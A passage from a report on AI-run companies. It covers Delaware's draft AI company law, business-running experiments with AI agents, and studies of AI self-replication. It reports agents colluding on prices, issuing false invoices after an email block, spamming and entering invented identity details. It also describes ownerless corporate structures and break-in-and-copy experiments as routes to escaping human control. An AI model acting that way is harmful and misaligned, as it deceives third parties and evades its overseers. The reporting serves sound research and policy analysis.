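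The additional shield depends on the company's capital at the time of the act. If the company had $105,000 in cash when the goods were ruined and $90,000 the next morning, the member keeps the protection. If the company had too little capital when the act occurred, topping up the account afterwards does not restore the protection. If the company's balance changes every hour, the two sides could spend a long time reconstructing a single day's accounts.

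Full capitalization does not protect a member who used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. The draft defines "willful" to include violations that the member should have recognised. The member is also liable for allowing business that they knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. Members remain responsible for their own conduct under other laws, so a member who carelessly set up the agent might be sued for negligence.

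The duty to top up capital may be a bigger threat to the member than any of these exceptions. If the company in the earlier example, with $400,000 in assets and $250,000 in liabilities, lost a lawsuit for $1 million, its liabilities would rise to $1.25 million and it would need assets of more than $1.35 million. Read literally, the draft would require the member to contribute over $950,000 and would let a creditor enforce this. The owner of an ordinary LLC would normally have no such duty.

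This duty is hard to reconcile with the basic liability shield, under which the member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court could do so by holding that the member owes the money to the company and not to its creditors, but the member would still lose the same amount. It might instead read the duty narrowly, perhaps by holding that it ends once the member dissolves the company. The draft provides that the *member's* dissolution does not excuse the duty, but it does not address the company's dissolution.

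According to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would protect its owners as intended. The top-up duty is one good reason to doubt that it would. By contrast, Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that this protection seemed too generous and lacked a developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

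Both could be right, because much depends on who the member is. A large corporation with plenty of assets might have to pay for nearly everything its AIC did. If the member is an LLC with $20,000 in the bank, creditors can enforce the top-up duty only against that $20,000, because limited liability protects the LLC's owners.

During the test, there would always be a second company of this kind. Chapter 81 allows a human being to be a member, but Chapter 80 admits only Delaware entities to the sandbox and defines "entity" to exclude individuals. An entrepreneur would therefore have to form an LLC and have it apply. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalized themselves, which should keep out the shell companies with the least money. However, the draft defines "adequately capitalized" only for AICs and does not explicitly require applicants to stay well funded afterwards.

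### Could an AIC end up without an owner?

The draft blocks the simplest version of Bayern's technique. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, with no grace period like the 90 days in RULLCA, and the operating agreement cannot change this. Membership ends automatically when a human member dies, goes bankrupt or becomes unable to perform the role, or when a member company dissolves. An AIC also cannot be the member of another AIC, so two of them cannot own each other. One member can still own several AICs, which raises the separate problem of a business that splits its risks among many companies.

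A harder case is an AIC whose member is a zero-member LLC. The draft accepts any Delaware LLC as a member and does not require that LLC to have human members. Suppose a founder forms an LLC, has it form an AIC, and then withdraws from the LLC, whose operating agreement has software make all its decisions. If that software is the same AI agent that manages the AIC, the AIC would formally have a member with the power to retrain the agent, amend the company's purpose and start lawsuits, but the agent would be supervising itself.

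This can work only if the LLC survives. Under Delaware's LLC statute, a company that has lost its last member ordinarily dissolves unless a successor joins within 90 days or another period set in the operating agreement. If the LLC dissolves, it stops being the AIC's member, and the AIC dissolves too. The founder would do better with Bayern's two-company version, in which two LLCs own each other and one also owns the AIC. The ban on AICs owning AICs would not apply, because neither LLC is an AIC.

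The founder's departure might also go unnoticed. A transfer of the AIC takes effect only after an amendment to its public certificate. But when someone leaves the LLC that is the AIC's member, the LLC remains the member, so the certificate doesn't change.

The AIC must still give its registered agent, the local firm that accepts legal papers for it, the name of a living human being as its "member representative". But the member chooses this representative, who could be a hired stranger with no authority to overrule the software. The registered agent must have a staffed office in Delaware, though it mainly forwards documents.

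Chapter 81 alone therefore does not reliably prevent an AIC from becoming ownerless in practice. The sandbox probably would prevent this, since officials vet each applicant, can demand its records and can shut down a company whose activities they consider contrary to public policy. The gap would matter more if Delaware made the form permanent. Spotlight Delaware reported that, according to Patibanda-Sanchez, the state wants to move the AIC Act "out of the sandbox" if the test goes well. Requiring an identified person to control the top of the ownership chain would close the gap.

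### How the test would run

A committee with ten voting members would decide who enters the sandbox. The members would be the chair of the AI commission, Delaware's chief justice, the Secretary of State and the Attorney General, together with lawyers, AI specialists and other appointees. Applicants would explain what they want to test, what could go wrong and how they would wind the business down, and list any state laws from which they want an exemption. The agency responsible for a law could veto an exemption from it, and participants would remain subject to criminal law, consumer protection law and civil damages.

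The applicant must swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its AI agent when the test ends, or sooner if officials revoke its permission. It must also describe its emergency measures for stopping the agent. The draft does not require the applicant to demonstrate that it can stop the agent, but the committee must be satisfied that it has a sufficient plan. The oath is useful against a careless owner, who can be punished for swearing falsely, but less useful when an owner sincerely believes in an off switch that turns out not to work.

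Each test must finish within 24 months. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must disclose who its member is, when the test is due to end, how to complain and that Delaware does not endorse it. Anyone who then deals with the AIC accepts that only the Court of Chancery can hear disputes about the transaction.

An AIC in the sandbox might not be able to sell to the public. The draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, and this again excludes individuals. Read literally, the rule would let an AIC sell software to a bakery organised as a company but not to an individual, so it could not operate a shop like Andon Market, which an AI agent runs in San Francisco. The drafters may not have intended this, because the disclosures that counterparties must receive include how to raise consumer protection matters. In any case, the limit would not protect a bystander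 whom the company harmed without doing business with them, and who would have received no warning.

Officials could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC to dissolve if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. A participant could appeal the administrator's decision to the committee but could not seek judicial review of the committee's decision under the state's administrative procedure law. The state could therefore stop a company quickly, but the company would have little protection against a bad decision.

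The public would learn much less than officials. Records that participants submit, including their periodic reports, would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, though officials could share them with other agencies, auditors and grand juries. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, identifies this exemption as the proposal's big transparency question. Some secrecy is easy to defend, since few companies would hand over details of their systems if competitors could request them. But the exemption covers more than trade secrets. If an AI manager caused an accident, the participant's report about it would be confidential unless it came out in a law enforcement case or the committee chose to publish it.

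The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test. The sandbox would last 30 months from its launch, while the Act would expire 36 months after becoming law. If the state took the full six months allowed for the launch, the sandbox and the Act would end together, and the committee might not publish its report until after the Act had expired. Legislators who wanted to keep the AIC would then have to extend the Act before seeing the final report.

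### The case for the bill, and the reaction

John Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez make the case for the AIC in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). Nay runs Norm Ai, and his academic work with Gervais supplied the idea of "attribution without status". Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that banning AI-run companies would probably fail because the technology already makes them possible. They say a recognised legal form would give courts a defined entity to award damages against and make an agent's conduct traceable. Without one, they expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach.

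The argument about traceability is sound. An AIC has a registered name, a known member, money set aside and a log of its manager's actions, while an agent that trades through someone's personal account may have none of these. It is less clear that the law currently lacks someone to hold liable. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, and an owner who uses an AI agent without a company faces unlimited claims, which an AIC would cap.

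The offshore argument has a different weakness: the AIC is voluntary, and an operator who wants to stay anonymous would not apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The sandbox would attract businesses willing to be watched, so Delaware could learn how well-run AI companies behave but not much about the ones that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez most want to bring within the law.

Delaware also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit". Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the framework, has an interest too. Spotlight Delaware reported that it was unclear whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the bill. In April 2026 the billionaire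 Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency with a steady value. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative.

Under the draft, an AIC could run any business except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether that included a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz conceded the point but doubted that any company would try. The committee could reject such an application, and federal nuclear law would still apply. Outside a sandbox, the draft's main limit would be its requirement that an AIC have enough capital for its business.

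Jenkins, who writes for a website for corporate lawyers, asked why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* suggests that the AIC may be an entirely new challenge for directors' and officers' insurance, which covers the people who run companies against claims over their decisions. An AIC may buy insurance for its member, but the draft does not require it to insure against harm its manager does to others.

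Opposition has also come from Congress. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer to ask for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot. In the title of his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, he complained of a "lack of transparency". The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

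The inquiry may not last. Sprunt (2026) reported in *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* that by mid-November the Democrat Robert Garcia was preparing to take over as the committee's chair and had begun by telling 13 allies of President Trump to preserve their records. As chair, Garcia will be able to decide whether to pursue Delaware as well.

As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the draft bill in the General Assembly, according to Quinn. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, expects legislators to consider it in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber.

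### Argentina and the European two-tier design

Argentina's bill covers automated companies and DAOs together. It keeps humans in some roles and does not give everyone involved limited liability, whereas Delaware's approach relies on money inside the company. Someone with unlimited liability gives creditors a second source of payment and has a strong reason to watch what the software does. But this protection depends on the person's wealth, and a business could give that role to someone with few assets, much as it could put a thinly funded LLC above an AIC.

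The European design divides the business between two companies. The AI system runs the operating company, which signs the contracts and owes the debts. Humans must control the holding company that owns it. An AIC with a corporation as its member would have a similar structure, but Delaware's draft doesn't require humans to control that corporation.

The lower company would be difficult to set up where the law requires human directors, as in Britain and Germany. The AI system could run such a company in practice but could not be its director. The two-tier structure alone also does little to protect creditors, because the holding company has limited liability like any other owner. The people in charge of the holding company could stop the system but would not necessarily have to pay for any damage it caused.

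### Would any of these systems be emancipated?

All three designs would let an AI system act in law through a company. Delaware's AI manager could make contracts, spend the company's money and decide when to distribute profits, but could not start a lawsuit. It might also support itself, since an AIC can pay for computing out of its sales. But the company would start with its member's cash, and its test would end within two years regardless of its performance.

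Human control keeps these systems from being emancipated. An AIC's member can retrain the manager and, unless the operating agreement provides otherwise, close the company at will. The exception is an AIC beneath an LLC that no human controls. If a court upheld that structure outside the sandbox, the manager would be emancipated, because it would have legal capacity and no person would have the right to direct or replace it at will.

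In the European design, the holding company owns the operating company, so the people who control the holding company can replace the system or close the operating company. The system is not emancipated as long as they keep that power. Whether a system would be emancipated under Argentina's proposal depends on what the required humans may do. If a person must pay the company's debts but cannot dismiss its AI manager, creditors can sue that person, but the arrangement gives no one control of the system.

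## Whether AI systems can run and adapt a business without people

Even with legal capacity, an AI system without an owner would have to earn enough to pay for the computing it runs on. It would also have to change its business when customers or prices changed.

An AI-run business is economically self-sufficient if its income covers its computing, fees, taxes and losses over a long period with no human rescue. The period has to be long because a business with $100,000 in the bank can lose money for a year before it fails. Computing costs have to be included because experimenters often pay them separately, which makes the business look more profitable than it is. Rescue includes unpaid help as well as money, such as somebody stepping in to cancel an illegal contract. Hiring people is not rescue if the business pays them, since ordinary companies do the same.

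No AI-run business in a published experiment appears to have met this definition. Vending machines have come closest.

### Vending machines, simulated and real

Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. In its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and unhappy customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

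In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance, $15,514.70 over five runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,181.87. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. The strongest models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find suppliers with good prices.

The simulation is easier than a real business in an important way, because customers turn up without any advertising. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

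A model can also reach a high balance through conduct that would get a real company into legal trouble. In a competitive version of the test, three models ran rival machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. They began coordinating their prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Real competitors who agreed on a minimum price would usually break competition law.

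In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius, a modified version of Anthropic's model Claude, run a small shop selling real snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, which Anthropic made public in June 2025, Claudius lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

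Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase. Claudius ran on newer models and had a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that showed what it had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London, and it lost money in far fewer weeks. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

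Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the business started making money despite Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

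People did a lot of the work. They delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and a human checked every purchase because Claudius had no access to a payment system. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven office vending machines, describes a fee the company charges for help with ordering and restocking. This help is close to ordinary outsourcing, and a self-sufficient business could pay for it.

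It is harder to estimate how much money human intervention saved. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree a fixed price for a large future delivery of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius offered another employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After a confused vote on what to call the chief executive, Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir now held the post. Anthropic's staff had to take back control, and in a company without people, an outsider might have kept the post.

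Anthropic's staff were fairly friendly customers. Futurism reports that when journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the system with a starting balance of $1,000, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought that humans could not do much better than the AI agent running the vending machine in Anthropic's office. He was speaking at a conference covered in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Before the event, about 25 *Fortune* journalists had asked another Andon agent, Vendo, to obtain supplies for it. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made and then ordered everything the night before. Most businesses involve many tasks at once, and Petersson acknowledged that the agents do well with a single task but struggle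 with a hundred at the same time.

### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Market is a physical shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and the goal of making a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours and selected the staff, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

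Within two weeks, Luna had made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*).

The founders were right. By mid-September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that rate the remaining money would last less than eight months, but the lease has well over two years left. The SFGate reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and had to order a root beer from Luna by telephone, although a clerk was standing at the counter.

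Accounts differ on how much Luna manages. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, reports that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. The clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Luna mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and repeatedly asked for its removal. Both accounts may be accurate, because an agent can make most of the decisions while people quietly ignore the bad ones.

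Luna's first dismissal of a worker, in August, depended on people at almost every stage. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and kept issuing warnings and arranging extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

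### Online businesses

An AI agent has a better chance of running an online business alone, because there are no shelves to stack. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, tests this with real money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each invented and ran five businesses, with $1,000 of capital for each. Andon Labs published the results on 5 December 2026.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The agents could also create sub-agents. The rules banned human help and unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

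After 77 hours all 15 businesses had lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | Spent little on advertising and turned customers away |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | Spent more on advertising than its sales could cover |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | Made promises that it could not yet keep |

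Astra came first because it did the least, applying the delivery rule so strictly that it refused customers it could have served. Fable's same-day funeral programme service had the highest revenue of the 15 businesses, $338, but also the largest loss, $503.

Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, while a typical human-run business manages about 4%. At 4%, its revenue would have been about $1,640, still slightly less than the roughly $1,710 its five businesses spent. The published figures also exclude computing costs, which would have added to the loss. Many human founders would also be losing money on the fourth day, though. Andon Labs concludes that the models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The test supports the first claim better than the second, because three days of trading are little evidence of whether a business would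 eventually make a profit.

An earlier experiment suggests how large the missing computing bill might be. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven models $300 and a computer each and telling them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. They spent about $360 on real transactions and about $2,800 on running the models, so each agent would have had to clear roughly $130 a day just to cover its computing.

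The agents also did things that could have exposed a company to lawsuits. Email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, so it switched to sending invoices, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and disabled the accounts. A business without people would have had nobody to step in, and the resulting claims would count among its losses. Almost every agent also spent most of the time idle, and one pause lasted more than 40 hours.

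These weaknesses also appear outside shops and sales. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where Hong works. None of the models met the group's standard for an employee.

### What still needs a human

AI agents can now attempt nearly every task in a small business, but people still provide the legal identity behind it.

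| Task | What AI agents have done | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chosen products, prices and opening hours | The law seldom requires a human, but people often correct mistakes |
| Buying and selling | Negotiated with suppliers, bought advertising and taken payments | People move physical goods and approved purchases in Project Vend |
| Hiring | Advertised jobs, held phone interviews and made offers | Andon Labs is the legal employer |
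| Bookkeeping | Tracked stock, costs and orders | Somebody has to catch false entries like Vendo's |
| Legal filings | Can draft the documents | A human usually has to sign or give their name |
| Payments | Used bank accounts and cards | A human normally has to pass the bank's identity checks |

The tasks in the last two rows are the hardest to automate because the obstacle is legal, so a better model would not remove it. The US Internal Revenue Service expects a company applying for a tax number to name a human "responsible party". US banks generally have to identify a person with significant control over a company before opening an account for it. The agents in the experiments started with accounts already in place. An AI-run company could pay someone to fill these roles, much as an AIC's member could hire a stranger as its representative, but that person might later claim real authority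 over the company's money.

The MMM-Bench agents had smaller problems of the same kind. Faisal reports that Astra would not agree to websites' terms for its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. Neon got further without people, but it twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form. Fable refused to do this, calling it "a false statement about identity". Neon was therefore more independent but less honest, and a provider that discovered the false details might close the account.

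Luna could probably have hired staff through its own LLC, since a company can employ people whether or not software manages it. Andon Labs chose to be the employer so that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI system's judgment alone. Lichtenberg reports that Andon Labs' café in Sweden, where an AI agent also recruited staff, passed a government labour inspection. This is some evidence that an AI manager can follow employment rules, although Andon Labs built in protections for its workers.

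### Changing the strategy, the tools and the instructions

A business that works today may fail next year, so a self-sufficient system also has to adapt. It could change its strategy, change its own tools and instructions, or improve the model it runs on.

AI agents already change strategy without human help. In Vending-Bench 2, successful agents switch suppliers when prices rise or a supplier goes out of business. Qwen also changed strategy quickly when it moved from emails to invoices. Choosing a good strategy and keeping to it is harder. Astra found that doing nothing lost the least money, which is sensible in a three-day contest but would gradually bankrupt a business that has rent to pay.

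AI systems can change tools and instructions to some extent. Luna wrote its own staff policy, and the MMM-Bench agents could create sub-agents to divide up the work. Modern models can also program well enough to build many of the tools a small business needs. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites estimates by the research group METR of the longest tasks a model can complete in half of attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026.

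Agents seem weaker at noticing when something needs to change. An agent that could write a new stock-control program in an hour gains little if it never realises that its stock records are wrong. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs diagnosed the problems, chose the new tools and rewrote the instructions. When Claudius and Cash exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" through the night, people eventually fixed the problem with firmer prompts. Luna's post describes asking "the Board" for help with broken tools and missing capabilities. Andon Labs now offers Pion, the platform behind its AI-run companies, to outside businesses, which should provide evidence from a wider range of businesses.

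### Improving the underlying model

Improving the model itself is much harder. In many evaluations over the past year, agents made progress on research tasks where success is easy to check, but AI research is often more open-ended. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* offers early evidence from two case studies. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper, and the paper's authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. A company with no people would have nobody to make that judgment, so its system might adopt a change that made it worse.

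Import AI is more optimistic and argues that AI systems already automate a major component of AI research. The two views are compatible, because writing and testing code is one large part of research and choosing what to try is another. Epoch AI divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one. These ratings may be more informative than asking whether AI systems can do research as a whole.

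A business may not need to invent anything to get a better model, however. Claudius improved partly because Anthropic moved it to newer versions of Claude, and an AI-run company could likewise rent a better model when one came out. If the system held its own weights, it could replace them with a newer model that anyone may download, or train them further on its own business records. Both are far easier than discovering a new training method. With such changes, the model running the company in five years might have little in common with the one its founder chose.

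### Drifting from the company's purpose

The behavior of software running a company depends on its instructions, notes and weights, and nothing automatically keeps these in line with any purpose stated in the company's documents. A human manager can also ignore that purpose, but the owners can read the accounts, object and appoint somebody else.

Suppose a founder sets up an LLC to sell affordable hearing aids and puts an AI agent in charge. Each month the agent tries small changes to its own instructions and keeps those that raise profit. One change promotes expensive batteries, another drops the cheapest hearing aid, and a third sells customers' details to advertisers. Each looks like a modest improvement on the month before. After two years the company makes most of its money from advertising, although the agent never aimed to abandon the founder's purpose.

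Profit is easier to measure than affordability, so the agent selects for profit. Earlier changes also affect how the agent judges later ones. If one change removes the instruction to keep prices low, the next version has no reason to reject a price rise. A second agent may not help much if it runs on the same model, as Cash's refunds suggest.

Drift can also happen without any deliberate change. Luna lost track of a policy it had written itself, and a company's purpose could drop out of an agent's working notes in the same way. Outsiders can also cause drift, as when Anthropic's employees persuaded Claudius that it had a new chief executive.

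An AIC's member would have a reason to check that the company keeps to its stated purpose, because the Delaware draft can make the member liable for business outside it. A zero-member LLC has nobody with that incentive. Its operating agreement may be impossible to amend while its software keeps changing, so the company's business could move further from the agreement every year. A founder could avoid a breach by stating the purpose as "any lawful activity", as many LLCs do, but the agreement would then not require the company to keep selling hearing aids.

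## Whether AI systems can copy themselves and keep the copies running

An AI system that runs on one server stops when that server does. If it has copies on other servers, the business it runs can carry on as long as one copy is running.

Self-replication takes more than copying a file. Besides the weights, a working replica needs its application code and a software environment to run in, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). To replicate repeatedly, a system has to meet four conditions:

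1. Weights: it can read and copy its own weights.
2. Computing power: it can get the use of a machine large enough to run them.
3. Money: it can pay for that machine, unless it steals the use of it.
4. Persistence: its copies survive crashes, unpaid bills and attempts to shut them down, or at least multiply faster than they disappear.

Most experiments cover the first two, because researchers can check within hours whether a copy is running. Nobody appears to have published a test of all four together.

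### Which systems can reach their own weights

Alibaba lets anyone download the weights of many of its Qwen models, and Meta did the same with Llama. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. An agent built on a downloadable model may have the model's weights on the same machine, but an agent built on a hosted model normally can't access its weights.

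In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested only downloadable models, because if an agent that relied on OpenAI's servers copied itself, both the original and the copy would stop when OpenAI switched the servers off. Similarly, Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, could copy its instructions and notes to a new computer, but both Lunas would still depend on Anthropic to run Claude.

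A hosted model could in theory train a successor instead of copying its weights. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several ways for a model to reproduce, including training a "child" model on its own output. Small models can replicate and evolve, with selection improving them over generations. Training a child model is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model. To replicate, the strongest models would therefore have to copy their weights out of their developers' computers.

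Keeping a model's weights private may only briefly delay public access to the same capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that downloadable models are four to eight months behind the best private ones. If only a private model can replicate itself today, a downloadable one may well be able to within a year. Nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have saved them.

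### Testing the skills separately: RepliBench

The UK government's AI Security Institute released a benchmark called RepliBench in 2025. It divides replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of a computer, setting up a copy on another computer and keeping it running there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families.

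The scoring was generous because a model needed only one success in ten attempts to pass. A model that succeeds 7% of the time has a better than even chance of passing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power but had more varied results on the other tasks.

RepliBench did not test whether a model could complete the tasks in sequence, which is much harder than completing any one of them. A system with a 50% chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four in about 6% of attempts.

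Success rates on the institute's simplified self-replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are now several generations old, so the 2025 scores are best read as a lower limit on what current models can do.

### The Fudan experiments, and whether they count

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process and first reported results in December 2024. They told an AI system to replicate itself on the machine it was already using and then did not intervene. The system succeeded in five of ten trials with Llama 3.1 70B and in nine of ten with Qwen2.5 72B.

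Pan and colleagues at Fudan concluded that AI systems had crossed a red line on self-replication. OpenAI and Google had recently tested stronger models and reported the lowest level of risk. The groups disagreed largely about what to test. The companies set tasks covering the skills needed for replication, and their models completed few of the important ones. Pan and colleagues set a single task, replication from start to finish, but gave the models several of the things they needed to complete it.

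To count as a success, the replica had to be running, separate from the original and able to do the same things. One success took more than 30 steps. In one failure, the system identified a possible conflict between programs and shut down its own model, which ended the trial. In others, the system using Llama did not account for its copy needing a running model.

But the system already controlled the computer, which had eight powerful chips and room for two full copies. Its weights and code were in the folder where it started work. It did not have to pay for the computer, and no administrator was looking for unusual programs. A technician could have done the same job by following an installation guide.

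The follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), reports a harder test. Each system had to log in to a separate target device, find out which software was missing, install it and transfer the weights. Of 32 systems, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. The smallest of these used a model with 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% at that size to 70% at 123 billion parameters.

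The researchers provided the target device and access to it, so neither study demonstrated self-replication if the term includes obtaining the computing power. The studies did show that by early 2025 ordinary downloadable models could copy themselves, which the companies' reassuring reports had given little reason to expect.

### Copying onto a machine that nobody handed over

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade added a step missing from earlier work: their agents had to break into another computer before installing a working copy of a model there. They ran more than 1,000 experiments.

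Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their scores therefore measure the ability to spread another model, while the Qwen scores measure self-replication. Air and colleagues excluded runs in which the model refused the task. The last column includes those runs as failures.

| Model doing the copying | Weights copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
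|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

Refusals make a large difference for GPT-5.4 and the bigger Qwen model. But they are a more useful safeguard for hosted models, because anyone who has a downloadable model can retrain it not to refuse.

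Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 nine months later. One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered this trajectory the new part of the study, although according to the article's headline, experts also think it is too soon to panic. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

The targets were easy. Each had one simple security flaw, no other defences and access to chips that could run the model, which few ordinary servers have. Copying the model was harder than breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs it did not refuse but produced a working copy in only 19%. Its most common problem was losing track of where its files were after it handed the copying to a second agent.

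The copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, the team started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single instruction. It spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, with each copy attacking the next target without human help. The team then ended the experiment.

That run succeeded, but longer chains break easily. In the main experiments with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would reach the third machine. A real program could keep trying, but each failure would give someone another chance to notice it.

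### Small models on household devices

Replication would be much harder to stop if it didn't need a datacentre. In October 2026 Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which describes experiments with small models on cheap internet-connected devices such as Android TV boxes. In these experiments, a model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Ordinary malicious software usually works only on devices its writer planned for, so this ability to cope with unfamiliar ones is new.

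Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach that level by the end of 2026, with small self-replicating systems possible soon after.

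One of critics' two main complaints is that the researchers removed some security steps from the tests, as Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the other is that the model in control ran elsewhere, so the experiments do not show self-replication.

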